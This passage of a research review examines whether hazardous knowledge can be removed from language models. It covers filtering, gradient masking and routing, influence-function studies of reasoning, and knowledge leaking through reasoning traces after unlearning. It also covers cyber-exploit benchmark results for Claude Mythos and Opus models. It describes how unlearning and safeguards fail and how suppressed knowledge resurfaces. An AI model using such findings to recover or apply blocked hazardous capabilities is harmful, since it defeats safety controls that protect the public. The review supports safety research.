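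Shilov and colleagues tested the method on a model with 254 million weights trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted subject. Wikipedia's topic classifier assigned each article to a category, and biology made up 3.7% of the text. They reserved one of the 32 attention heads in each layer and 64 of the 4,096 units in each MLP. For comparison, they trained one model with a weak filter that removed only biology articles, and another with a strict filter that also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment.

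The table gives each model's compute penalty, which is how much less computation an unfiltered model would need to predict the same kind of text equally well. A penalty of 95% means the unfiltered model would match that model with only 5% of its own training. High penalties are better for biology, and low ones are better for the rest.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
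|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The negative numbers arise because the filtered models used the computation saved by skipping biology to train on more general text. Selective gradient masking removed slightly more biology than either filter and kept more of the neighbouring subjects than the strict filter did, but it made general training about 5% less efficient. A second experiment, with military history and warfare as the unwanted subject, showed similar trends.

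The 38% penalty on neighbouring subjects has two possible explanations. This model had trained on all the medicine and chemistry articles, yet it was much worse at them than the model trained with the weak filter. Shilov and colleagues think it learned less biology from those articles, which would be the intended effect. But some of the medicine and chemistry may also have been stored in the reserved weights and lost when those weights were deleted. The average error on these articles doesn't separate the biology in them from the rest, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

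Shilov and colleagues also checked whether a few words accounted for the higher error on biology. A model that had lost only some rare names might fail badly on those names and predict everything else well. They corrected the models' scores for words that had become extremely improbable, then plotted the error for each token. The error had risen moderately across many biology tokens, with no small group of extreme failures, so the deletion affected more than a short list of terms. However, encyclopaedia articles mostly state facts, so the result provides little evidence about laboratory procedures.

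To test how durable the removal was, the researchers trained the models further on equal parts biology and other text. The model unlearned with RMU returned to the unfiltered model's level after 13 million biology tokens. The weakly filtered model needed 85 million, while the strictly filtered model and the one with weights reserved through selective gradient masking each needed 92 million. In a fairer comparison with a filtered model that had equal general knowledge, the model with reserved weights regained biology faster at first, then at about the same rate. It probably still held some hidden biology knowledge, but it had to relearn most of it.

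Document filtering outperformed RMU by a factor of more than six in this experiment, compared with 1.5 in the medical one. The two experiments used different models, texts and subjects, so neither ratio is a general measure of how well filtering resists retraining.

### Wrong and missing labels

No classifier will find every hazardous document, so it matters how the ones it misses affect the model. Shilov and colleagues tested this in a simpler setting, where they knew every correct label. They trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish, treated Spanish as the unwanted knowledge, and withheld the labels from some of the Spanish stories.

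With data filtering, the model learned from every Spanish story the filter missed, and its error on Spanish fell quickly as more got through. Selective gradient masking was much less sensitive to missed stories. When a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, was unlabelled, deleting the reserved weights left the model with about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000 tokens. Less than 1% of the information had leaked into the remaining weights. Among models with 8 to 64 million weights, the larger ones leaked less.

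The explanation seems to be a kind of absorption, in which the model comes to use the reserved weights for most of its Spanish processing, so new Spanish text trains them further. Shilov and colleagues took a model trained with correct labels, gave it new stories without labels, and measured how strongly each story would have changed each set of weights. Spanish stories would mainly have changed the reserved weights, even though nothing restricted the updates to them. The updates to the remaining weights were similar in size for both languages, so their size doesn't fully explain why so little Spanish leaked.

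These results come from Spanish, and Shilov and colleagues didn't measure the same flow for unlabelled biology. The Wikipedia experiment is only indirect evidence that it occurs there, since articles outside the biology category surely contained some biology and the model still did badly at the subject. Spanish is close to a best case, because nearly every word of a Spanish story identifies the language. Unlabelled biology in an article on medicine shares most of its words with the surrounding text, and a general lesson about repairing a procedure may have no distinctive vocabulary.

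### Localisation as a training choice

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, applied the idea to several hazardous subjects at once. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module for each subject to every layer, and a developer can switch each subject's modules on or off after training. They trained a model with 800 million weights on general text and small amounts of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialist code. Switching off a subject's modules removed the model's ability to predict text on that subject about as effectively as never training on it. Because each of the four subjects can be on or off, one training run gives 16 combinations.

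In tests on virology with models of 50 million to 5 billion weights, GRAM's results stayed close to those of data filtering at every size. When Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half of the training data, GRAM isolated the subjects much better than filtering did. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) has since applied gradient routing to unwanted behaviours in models of up to 32 billion weights.

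GRAM has a setting that controls how often the general weights also learn from a subject's text. A higher value makes the complete model better at the subject, but the model also retains more knowledge of it when the developer switches the module off. Roland and colleagues used a value of 0.5 for the hazardous subjects, so the general weights learned from about half of the batches. How localised a capability is therefore depends partly on how developers train the model. Knowledge that is spread through an ordinary model might be confined to a module by different training, but confining it this way doesn't show that it would have settled there under ordinary training.

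Confining a subject strictly to reserved weights can stop a model from learning it properly. Shilov and colleagues' model had a compute penalty of 85% on biology even before the reserved weights were deleted. In another version, they let biology text also train some shared weights and reserved 256 MLP units per layer instead of 64. This cut the penalty before deletion to 30%, while the penalty after deletion was still 88%. A model may need weights that it also uses for other subjects to learn biology well, but the additional reserved units may also explain part of the improvement.

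Overlap between subjects limits both methods. In an experiment on children's stories, Roland and colleagues found that a model never trained on stories about a deadline predicted them as well as the unfiltered model had after 65% of its training. Stories about deadlines use much the same language and plots as other stories. For biology on Wikipedia, the filtered models only reached the level that normal training reaches in about its first 5%. The two measures are calculated slightly differently, but the difference is large and suggests that removing a subject works best when few other texts teach the same thing. A general skill at repairing procedures would be more like the deadline stories than like biology, since many other texts would teach it.

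Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* acknowledges that some capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly. The paper's tests measured only how well models predict text. None of Anthropic's Claude models uses GRAM.

### Removing only the terms or only the procedures

All of these experiments remove or route a subject's facts, terms and instructions together. To separate the effects of terms and instructions, developers could train four models on the same documents, hiding the same number of tokens from each. They would hide only the terms from the first model. From the second, they would hide only the passages that explain how to do something or what to do when it fails, leaving names and definitions in place. They would hide both from the third, and random tokens from the fourth to measure the effect of hiding text regardless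 of its content.

Rathi and Radford's labelling method is a rough starting point. Without the rule that spreads a label to neighbouring tokens, it would mark mostly the strongly medical words, so "catheter" would be removed and "insert the" might stay. Procedural passages would be harder to label, but a language model could mark the sentences that give steps or explain failures.

The choice of placeholder would affect the result. If one blank replaced every sourdough term, the model might read that a baker mixes a blank, waits for the blank and then adds the blank, and it couldn't tell the levain from the dough. If each term were always replaced by its own invented name, the model could still learn everything about levains, and with a short glossary it should do as well as the unfiltered model. Comparing the two kinds of placeholder would show whether a capability depends on the names themselves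 or on telling apart the things they name.

The developers would then test the models on three kinds of question: definitions, ordinary procedures, and failures that appear in no training document. For the last kind, they would supply a glossary so that a missing word couldn't cause a wrong answer. If the capability depends mainly on terms, the model that lost only the procedures should still be able to handle a slack dough. If it depends mainly on subject-specific procedures, that model should do badly even with the glossary, while the model that lost only the terms should recover. If both models recover, and larger ones recover more, the skill probably comes from general reasoning that neither filter removed.

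This experiment would need larger models than those in the medical study, because testing whether filtering removes the ability to diagnose a slack dough requires a model that has that ability before filtering.

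## Where reasoning procedures come from and whether they can be unlearned

Filtering experiments show what a model cannot do without certain text. Researchers can also estimate which training documents contributed to a finished model's answer. If the skill of following a procedure came from a few documents, developers could find and delete them, but this would be hopeless if the skill came from thousands of ordinary documents.

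### Tracing an answer back to documents

Measuring a document's contribution exactly requires removing it, retraining the model and comparing the answers, which takes too much computation to repeat for millions of documents. An influence function instead estimates, from the finished model alone, how an answer would change if one document had counted for slightly more in training.

Suppose training finds the weights $\theta$ that minimize the average loss $L$ over $N$ documents, and a researcher gives one document $x$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$:

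$$\theta^*(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(x_i,\theta) + \epsilon\,L(x,\theta)\right]$$

Let $f(\theta)$ be the log probability that the model gives to a particular answer. The influence of $x$ is the rate at which $f$ changes as $\epsilon$ rises from zero:

$$I_f(x) = -\nabla f(\theta^*)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(x,\theta^*)$$

The last factor, with the minus sign, gives the direction in which the weights would move to predict the document better. $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. It measures how quickly predictions on the whole training set get worse as the weights move in each direction, so multiplying by its inverse shrinks movement that would make those predictions much worse. The first factor converts the remaining movement into a change in how likely the answer is. A positive score means that giving the document more weight in training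 would make the answer more likely. For example, an article on overproofed bread might make a model more likely to suggest a shorter proof for a slack dough.

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) calls this a local analysis because it considers only a tiny change in one document's weight. The estimate may not hold for a much larger change, such as deleting a thousand documents. For a model with 7 billion weights, $H$ would have 7 billion rows and columns, so researchers use a rough approximation, usually EK-FAC.

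### Facts and school mathematics

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used influence functions to compare how models recall facts with how they reason. They studied two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, trained on the same data. They sampled 5 million documents of 512 tokens each from that data, about 2.5 billion tokens in total, and ranked the documents by their influence on each model's answers to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions.

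The factual questions were about things like the height of the tallest mountain, and each model answered half of its set correctly. The reasoning questions were school mathematics. Both models calculated the slope of a line through two points. The smaller model also did two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, and the larger one solved simple equations for $x$. Each model got its reasoning tasks right at least 80% of the time when it worked step by step.

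Ruis and colleagues searched each question's 500 most influential documents, the top 0.01%, for its answer. They found the answers to 55% of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one, whose factual questions were more obscure. For the reasoning questions, they found 7.4% and none. They also report the smaller model's reasoning result as two questions, which would be 5% of 40. For both of those questions, the steps of the answer came from separate documents.

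The influential documents for reasoning questions often showed how to do the same kind of calculation with other numbers. A document showing how to calculate a slope, in code or in mathematics, was among the 100 most influential for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. Documents from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites popular with programmers, were about ten times as common near the top of the rankings as in the training data. Wikipedia and trivia pages were prominent for factual questions.

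In three of the four combinations of model and task, a document's influence on one reasoning question predicted its influence on others of the same type. Most pairs of factual questions showed no such correlation. The similar wording of the mathematics questions could have produced this pattern, so Ruis and colleagues repeated the analysis with questions that looked alike but already contained the answer. The correlation mostly disappeared, so wording seemed to explain little of it. Some of the rest seemed to come from the formatting of the steps, but most seemed to come from the procedure.

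Individual documents also influenced answers to reasoning questions less than answers to factual questions, relative to how much information each answer contained. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models were combining procedures learned from many documents rather than looking up stored answers.

### How far to trust the estimates

The answers missing from the top 500 documents are weaker evidence than the percentages suggest, because many of them may not have been anywhere in the sample of 5 million. Ruis and colleagues searched part of the remaining documents and found at least one step of the answer for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, but a complete answer for only one. For the slope questions and equations together, they found only three steps.

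A better comparison uses only documents known to contain an answer or part of one. For the smaller model, 9 of 43 such documents for reasoning questions ranked in the top 0.02%, compared with 35 of 73 for factual questions. For the larger model, 4 of 7 did for reasoning questions, compared with 15 of 17 for factual ones. The difference remains but is much smaller, and the larger model's sample is tiny.

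The claim that reasoning draws on many documents also needs qualifying. In the larger model, the top-ranked documents accounted for a larger share of the total influence on reasoning questions than on factual ones, although Ruis and colleagues say this could be noise. All the slope procedures in that model's top 100 lists came from just eight documents, and one worksheet on the order of operations reached the top 10 for 11 of the 20 arithmetic questions. So a few documents may matter for many questions, although each contributes little to any one answer. The full training data presumably contains many more like them.

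Ruis and colleagues checked the method by retraining. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model further on 8,000 reading questions, some of which required subtraction or counting, then removed the 2,000 most influential examples and repeated the training. Accuracy fell to 38%, compared with 57% after removing 2,000 random examples. They lacked the resources to run the same check on pretraining data, so we don't know whether deleting the slope documents would make either model worse at slopes. In the Alignment Forum post on filtering by estimated influence, the filtering usually worked no better than random removal.

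None of the follow-up work repeats the original experiment, and some of it gives reason to doubt EK-FAC, the tool used in that experiment. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) reports that EK-FAC performed poorly on a model with 2.8 billion weights and that repeating the calculation with the same settings sometimes gave different results. Shared tokens explained much of the influence in small models. The test covered only 400 training examples. Earlier work also found that larger models depend more on abstract similarities, so Cohere's models may be less affected.

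*Under the Influence* (2026), which tests influence functions on pretraining under controlled conditions, objects that Ruis and colleagues did not explicitly verify that the high-scoring documents had the properties relevant to the model's behaviour. Ruis and colleagues did read and classify many of these documents, but finding a slope formula in a highly ranked document doesn't show whether the formula or the document's layout and symbols caused the high ranking.

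Training experiments provide more direct support for the general idea. In *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), models first trained on abstract data generated by simple algorithms, with no real subject matter, which helped them learn from ordinary language, code and mathematics afterwards. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) suggests that a model might acquire reasoning mechanisms this way, independently of particular facts. These skills are elementary, far simpler than planning an experiment, but the models could not have learned them from distinctive terms. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) applied influence functions to later training and found that models scored highest in both mathematics and coding when that training mixed hard mathematics problems with easier coding tasks.

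### If the finding carries over to hazardous subjects

If models learn laboratory or hacking procedures the way these models seem to have learned to calculate slopes, no short list of documents or terms would contain the procedure, because models could learn it from harmless texts. A developer could delete every paper on a dangerous organism and still leave thousands of protocols for growing, measuring and troubleshooting harmless ones.

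Ruis and colleagues did not test this. Their questions came from school mathematics, which has many worked examples online, and each question had one right answer. None involved repairing a procedure that had failed.

Their results also support a general reasoning skill less than the argument needs. Influence scores correlated between questions of the same type, but mostly not between different types. Documents that helped with slopes generally weren't the ones that helped with equations, though both are elementary algebra. If hazardous procedures work the same way, a model would learn each technique from texts about that technique. Filtering the training data would fail for techniques that harmless laboratories also use, but could succeed for techniques specific to the hazard. A model trained without medical text produced a useless guide to lung maintenance, which would fit this explanation.

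Sampling would also be a more serious problem. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the models might depend on documents too rare to appear in a random sample, but they consider this unlikely. They are surely right about adding and multiplying small numbers, but a model's knowledge of a specialized laboratory technique could well come mainly from a handful of rare papers.

### Forgotten answers in written reasoning

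Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can also check this text, called a reasoning trace, for knowledge that remains after unlearning. In *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025) applied RMU to two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They then used OpenAI's o3-mini to sort the models' traces on WMDP questions into four groups. Only irrelevant traces counted as successful forgetting. The other three groups were for traces that contained relevant knowledge, correctly ruled out a wrong option, or pointed to the right answer.

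The smaller model still produced a trace in one of those three groups for 19.7% of the test questions. Telling the model to skip its reasoning lowered the figure only to 18.9%, and penalizing words such as "wait", which often introduce second thoughts, lowered it only to 19.6%.

Wang, Fan and colleagues therefore designed R²MU, which applies RMU to reasoning as well as to documents. They split each hazardous passage into segments and had the model write a trace $r_i$ about each one. The method then minimizes

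$$L_{\text{RMU}} + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert h_\theta(r_i) - c\,u\rVert^2\right] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h_\theta(r) - h_0(r)\rVert^2\right]$$

The first term is ordinary RMU. The second pushes the activations on the $N$ hazardous traces towards the same random target. The third keeps the activations on each worked solution $r$ to a mathematics problem close to the original model's.

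All figures in the table are percentages. The reasoning column averages accuracy on two mathematics tests and one of graduate-level science.

| Model | Method | Traces with leaks | WMDP accuracy | Reasoning | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | Original | 72.5 | 61.8 | 52.7 | 53.0 |
| 8B | RMU | 19.7 | 30.7 | 49.5 | 46.0 |
| 8B | R²MU without mathematics term | 1.0 | 32.4 | 0.0 | 45.6 |
| 8B | R²MU | 1.0 | 30.9 | 52.6 | 46.4 |
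| 14B | Original | 86.5 | 75.7 | 65.7 | 73.4 |
| 14B | RMU | 31.2 | 30.6 | 48.9 | 68.2 |
| 14B | R²MU without mathematics term | 0.8 | 31.0 | 16.9 | 68.2 |
| 14B | R²MU | 0.0 | 30.7 | 63.0 | 68.4 |

RMU suppressed most of the leaks, but fewer than the fall in WMDP accuracy suggests. The 19.7% figure covers all the test questions, including the 30.7% that the model still answered correctly, so some leaking traces may have led to right answers. The figure also includes traces that merely mention something relevant.

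In *R-TOFU*, Yoon, Jeung and No (2025) studied the same problem with TOFU's invented authors. They had GPT-4o write a reasoning trace in the style of DeepSeek-R1 for each of the 4,000 questions, and trained a model on the traces and answers. They then compared unlearning methods that trained on the answer, the trace or both, and scored each method's forgetting from 0 to 1.

Training on answers alone left the reasoning almost intact. When the model learned to answer "I don't know" about 1% of the authors, its forgetting score was 0.92 for answers but only 0.08 for reasoning traces. Also replacing the traces with rambling reasoning that ended in uncertainty gave scores of 0.68 for answers and 0.53 for traces. The traces unsurprisingly survived the first method, since the training did not target them. Still, the result shows that a model can learn to withhold an answer and remain able to write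 the facts in the reasoning before it.

Later work casts doubt on the remedies and on some of the scores. Maccoby and Wang (2026), in *REDaCT*, tested R²MU on R-TOFU and found that 95% to 100% of its responses on the forget set were repeated tokens or other gibberish. They used settings that Wang, Fan and colleagues had chosen for other data, which may have made the problem worse. But if R²MU behaves similarly on WMDP, its 1% leak rate there is weak evidence of forgetting, because the judge would count gibberish as irrelevant and therefore as a success.

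R-TOFU's scoring has the same weakness. Two of its three measures of forgetting in the trace give higher scores to text that differs from the original trace. On 96% of the prompts in the largest forget set, R²MU's gibberish scored better on these measures than a coherent refusal. When Maccoby and Wang had a language model check for the facts that should have been forgotten, the gradient methods trained on traces still leaked them in 62% to 90% of answers.

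Their own method, REDaCT, does not change the model's weights. A small classifier checks the trace sentence by sentence. At the first leak, the system cuts off the trace and inserts a learned set of numbers that steers the model towards a refusal. No answers leaked in their tests, but like ARIA, REDaCT controls what the model writes and removes nothing from the model itself. *GUARD* (2026) similarly criticizes earlier methods for disrupting traces without giving the model a safe way to continue.

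### Most of the leaks are facts

These leaks, like answers recovered by rewording a question, don't show that the unlearned knowledge was procedural. R-TOFU's questions are about the lives and books of invented authors, which involve no procedure. In some cases, unlearned answers came back when Yoon, Jeung and No made the model skip or shorten its reasoning, so it could recall them without working anything out.

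*ShadowBench* (Maharjan and Liu, 2026) shows how a reasoning trace can help with pure recall. Its questions describe a person without naming them and ask which other fact is true of that person. After three kinds of unlearning aimed at Elon Musk, the reasoning model Qwen3-8B still answered 58% to 69% of the questions it had got right before, and it named him in about nine traces out of ten. For other well-known subjects, the name it was meant to forget appeared in more than 74% of traces.

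The name seems to have helped the model. When Maharjan and Liu took 50 questions that Qwen3 had answered correctly and told it not to mention the name while reasoning, accuracy fell from 100% to 63%. The instruction may have distracted the model, but the result fits the earlier evidence that names trigger factual recall. Here, the model supplied the missing term in its reasoning, which if anything suggests that terms matter, at least for recalling facts about famous people. For obscure subjects, the models never wrote the forgotten name but still answered 60% to 90% of the questions, so the name can't always be necessary.

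*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) found that models can reveal facts they were made to forget when asked questions that require several steps, sometimes more easily than when asked directly. This resembles the earlier rewording tests. The benchmark covers only explicit factual knowledge, and although combining two facts takes some reasoning, the researchers had not tried to remove that reasoning.

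Even when a reasoning trace reveals unlearned information that the answer leaves out, the difference is hard to interpret. In *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) taught a model a distinctive phrase about each of 60 invented authors, then applied NPO to the answers only. Given the first six tokens of a phrase, the model completed it in 60% of its answers and 83% of its traces. Many researchers would interpret the 23-point gap as a measure of hidden memory.

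Li, Fan and Zhuang kept the weights fixed and replaced each trace with a short neutral sentence. Correct answers fell to 37% in one training run but rose to 100% in another with a different random seed. The gap therefore depends heavily on what the model has just written, and they conclude that the gap neither proves nor rules out hidden memory. With another model, the software that separated traces from answers failed on most responses because the model had left out the marker that ends the trace.

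Their caution applies more to the size of the gap than to the leaks themselves. If a model writes out a made-up phrase after seeing only its first six tokens, the rest must have come from its weights, so a leaked fact is still good evidence that suppression was incomplete.

The WMDP traces could contain inference as well as facts, since a model may rule out a wrong option either by reasoning or by remembering that it is false. Wang, Fan and colleagues did not separate these cases or test whether the model could apply the leaked reasoning to a new problem.

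### Suppressing the reasoning itself

The version of R²MU without the mathematics term, which scrambles the model's reasoning about hazardous passages, reduced the smaller model's score to zero on all three reasoning tests, although its MMLU score stayed close to that under ordinary RMU. NPO also reduced the larger model's score to zero on all three. Unlearning can evidently disable reasoning far beyond the subject it targets.

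One explanation is that the model uses the same procedural skills in biology and mathematics, so training against them in one subject damages them in the other. But the traces in both subjects also share a style, with the same openings, hesitations and changes of mind. Training could have made the model unable to write in that style while leaving its knowledge of how to solve problems intact. The repeated tokens that Maccoby and Wang reported look more like this kind of breakdown.

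Adding worked mathematics solutions to the training prevented nearly all of the damage, while the leaks stayed close to zero. So the model could learn to reason about mathematics yet fail to reason about hazardous biology. It may distinguish the two by their vocabulary, as RMU seems to do. If so, the method suppresses reasoning wherever certain cues appear but leaves the procedural skill in place. Wang, Fan and colleagues did not test whether the suppression survives adversarial prompts or further training. They also did not separately test harmless laboratory problems, which would have similar cues and require nearly the same skill.

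## Hacking and laboratory work: capabilities that consist of doing

Most of the evidence so far comes from question-answering tests, and a model that does well on them may still be unable to do anything useful in the subject. Hacking and laboratory work are harder tests because success means producing a result, such as access to a computer or a dish of living cells. A model can carry out a whole hacking task itself, but in a laboratory it usually advises a person, so the result also depends on that person's manual skill and observation.

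### Claude Mythos Preview

Software often contains flaws that let an outsider do things its owner never intended. An attacker has to find such a flaw and then exploit it to gain access. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its new model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because it was so good at finding and exploiting these flaws.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which Anthropic put a program and its source code on a computer cut off from the internet and gave the model a short, general instruction to look for flaws. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to check, and revised its guess if it was wrong. It found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security.

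The team concentrated on undiscovered flaws because a model that reproduces a known one may just be remembering the published solution. The model could still have recalled the general type of flaw from its training data. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated the model on a par with elite security researchers but said the model had found no entirely new classes of flaw. The model was apparently applying familiar ideas to new code, which is close to what this report calls procedural reasoning.

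Anthropic's Opus 4.6 turned known Firefox flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. A later model, Mythos Preview, did so 181 times in a repeat of the experiment. Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to do this. They attribute the ability to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which they say also made the model better at repairing flaws.

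If this explanation is right, no list of hacking terms could have prevented the jump. But it is a developer's explanation of its own model, and Anthropic did not test it by training a second model on different data. The phrase "not explicitly trained" is also compatible with training material that included a lot of security writing and perhaps some security exercises.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June. The research group combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, into a single index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

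The gain in finding flaws was harder to establish. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws reported in May was 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had provided up to $100 million in credits for the search, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, a heavily checked program that its maintainers had already scanned with other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI also cites a claim by the startup AISLE that some small open models can recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased.

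The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports continued improvement on self-contained hacking challenges and significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps, which suggests that the model was better at carrying out long tasks.

### Models trained without hacking tasks

Anthropic's later models are a better test of where the ability comes from. According to *Introducing Claude Opus 5* (July 2026), Anthropic avoided training Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on cyber tasks. Opus 5 still became much better at them, which Anthropic attributes to the model's greater general ability.

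The table shows results with safeguards switched off, from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 and its earlier card for Opus 4.8. In the Firefox test, the model received known flaws and tried to exploit them. In OSS-Fuzz, it had to find a flaw in one of about 830 targets and then exploit it. ExploitBench measures the average number of exploitation stages, out of 16, that a model completes.

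| Model | Firefox, at least partial success | Firefox, working exploit | OSS-Fuzz, any flaw found | OSS-Fuzz, full exploits | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 35.2% | 1.2% | – | 0 | 3.66 |
| Opus 4.8 | 68.8% | 8.8% | 38.5% | 0 | 5.56 |
| Mythos Preview | 86.8% | 70.8% | 76.7% | 12 | 9.90 |
| Opus 5 | 87.2% | 52.4% | 79.4% | 4 | 10.14 |
| Mythos 5 | 90.0% | 88.4% | 80% | 13 | 10.80 |

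The share of Firefox attempts that ended in a working exploit rose from 8.8% with Opus 4.8 to 52.4% with Opus 5, although Anthropic left cyber tasks out of training for both models. This is good evidence that much of the skill comes with general ability. The models may still have learned things specific to hacking from security writing in their pretraining data, which Anthropic does not report filtering out.

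In OSS-Fuzz, Opus 5 found flaws about as often as Mythos 5 but completed only 4 full exploits, compared with 13 for Mythos 5. The gap was similar in the Firefox test, where Mythos 5 turned 221 of its 225 partial successes into working exploits and Opus 5 turned 131 of its 218. Anthropic interprets the Firefox result, too, as showing that the models are nearly equal at finding flaws, but the models received the flaws at the start, so partial success in this test measures an early stage of exploitation.

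A model that gets partway in 218 of 250 attempts presumably knows the vocabulary of the field. It falls short later, when it has to complete a long sequence of steps. A model can therefore know the terms used in hacking and still be unable to finish the task.

The missing cyber training may not explain the remaining gap. Anthropic says it did not explicitly train Mythos Preview for hacking either, and that model completed more Firefox exploits than Opus 5. The Opus and Mythos models may differ in other ways that matter, such as size. On ExploitBench, Opus 5 scored slightly higher than Mythos Preview had a few months earlier, although the two test runs differed in the number of attempts.

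The time allowed may also matter. ExploitGym, a benchmark of 869 known flaws, gives models either two or six hours for each one. The commentator Zvi points out in *Claude Opus 5* that Opus 5 came close to Mythos 5 with two hours but fell behind with six. Perhaps Mythos 5 makes better use of failed attempts. If so, the models differ more in persistence and fixing mistakes than in knowledge.

The AI Security Institute found almost no gap between an early version of Opus 5 and the two Mythos models in attacks on simulated computer networks. Opus 5 completed one attack from start to finish in 8 of 10 attempts, about as well as the Mythos models. In a better-defended network, it got one step further than any earlier model but completed fewer steps on average than the Mythos models. These networks contain common weaknesses such as outdated software and reused passwords, so attacking them may take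 less skill at building new exploits and more at planning.

CyScenarioBench tests planning more directly. A model has to choose between routes, follow constraints and recover from its own errors over a long operation. The security company Irregular wrote the scenarios from scratch and keeps them private, so a model can't have memorized them. On the nine challenges Anthropic used, the completion rate was 24.4% for Opus 4.8, 33.7% for Opus 5 and 47.0% for Mythos 5. Nine challenges is a small sample, but Opus 5 again improved on Opus 4.8 without training on cyber tasks.

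### Reducing hacking ability on purpose

If hacking is mostly general skill, developers shouldn't be able to reduce it much without making a model worse at ordinary programming. When Anthropic announced Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it said it had experimented during training with ways to "differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, meaning to lower them more than its other capabilities, but it did not describe the method.

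Claude Opus 4.7 improved at ordinary coding, while its score on one test of cyber skill stayed flat. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding* reports that the score on SWE-bench Pro, a test of real software engineering tasks, rose from 53.4% for Opus 4.6 to 64.3% for Opus 4.7. Mythos Preview scored 77.8%. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce a known flaw from a description, Opus 4.6 scored 74% and Opus 4.7 scored 73.1%.

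This looks like modest success, and it is the best public sign that a developer can hold back one skill while the other grows. However, Opus 4.7 might have scored higher on SWE-bench Pro without the reduction, and we could find out only by training an otherwise identical model without it. CyberGym was also close to its practical ceiling for the strongest models, so any model had less room to improve.

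The effect also did not last into the next model. Anthropic avoided training Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, but the model still scored 78.8% on CyberGym and produced seven times as many working Firefox exploits as Opus 4.7. Evidently, either leaving out those tasks reduces cyber capability less than whatever Anthropic did to Opus 4.7, or general progress outweighed both measures.

Unlearning results are more encouraging, but they cover only question answering. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports a method that greatly reduced scores on WMDP's cybersecurity questions while barely affecting scores on MMLU or on questions about general computing. A model could fail WMDP's questions and still find a security flaw by reading code.

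*LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) found that unlearning with one existing cybersecurity forget set caused a large drop in general capabilities. It also found that forget sets written by a language model worked about as well as the expert-made WMDP sets across two models, three unlearning methods and three subjects. Some of the damage that looks like overlap between hacking and general skill may therefore come from badly chosen forget sets.

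OpenAI trained a specialist model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. The Next Web reports that it did worse than the general model Sol at finding flaws and writing reports, which OpenAI attributed to shorter and less detailed write-ups. Sol also did best on ExploitBench with the standard limit of 300 turns, though the gap narrowed with 600. Specialised training improved the model at a narrow offensive task but not at the work around it. If hacking depended mainly on knowledge that general models lack, the specialist should have had a clearer advantage.

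Developers mostly leave the ability in place and block its use. Opus 5 uses the two-stage system described earlier, a probe and a language model. With safeguards on, Opus 4.8 reproduced only 1.0% of the CyberGym flaws and made no progress on Firefox. Anthropic lets Opus 5 look for flaws in source code, which programmers need to do to protect their own software. It blocks the model from building exploits, even though the two activities share nearly all their vocabulary.

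### What laboratory protocols leave out

A laboratory protocol is a written list of materials, quantities and steps. Two people can follow the same protocol and get different results, because some of the skill is tacit. An experienced researcher may see under the microscope that cells are unhealthy before any measurement confirms it, or know how gently to handle a pipette to avoid tearing them loose from the dish. Much of this knowledge is never written down, either because it is hard to put into words or because it seems too obvious to mention.

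*The TEA Set* (1974), by the sociologist Harry Collins, describes laboratories trying to copy a new type of laser. None of the laboratories he studied succeeded using written sources alone. Every successful group had been in contact with people who had already built one, though such contact didn't guarantee success.

If dangerous biology depends on knowledge of this kind, the critical skill would be procedural, but much of it might be missing from the text that models learn from. Models could not learn the missing part from that text, whether or not it was filtered.

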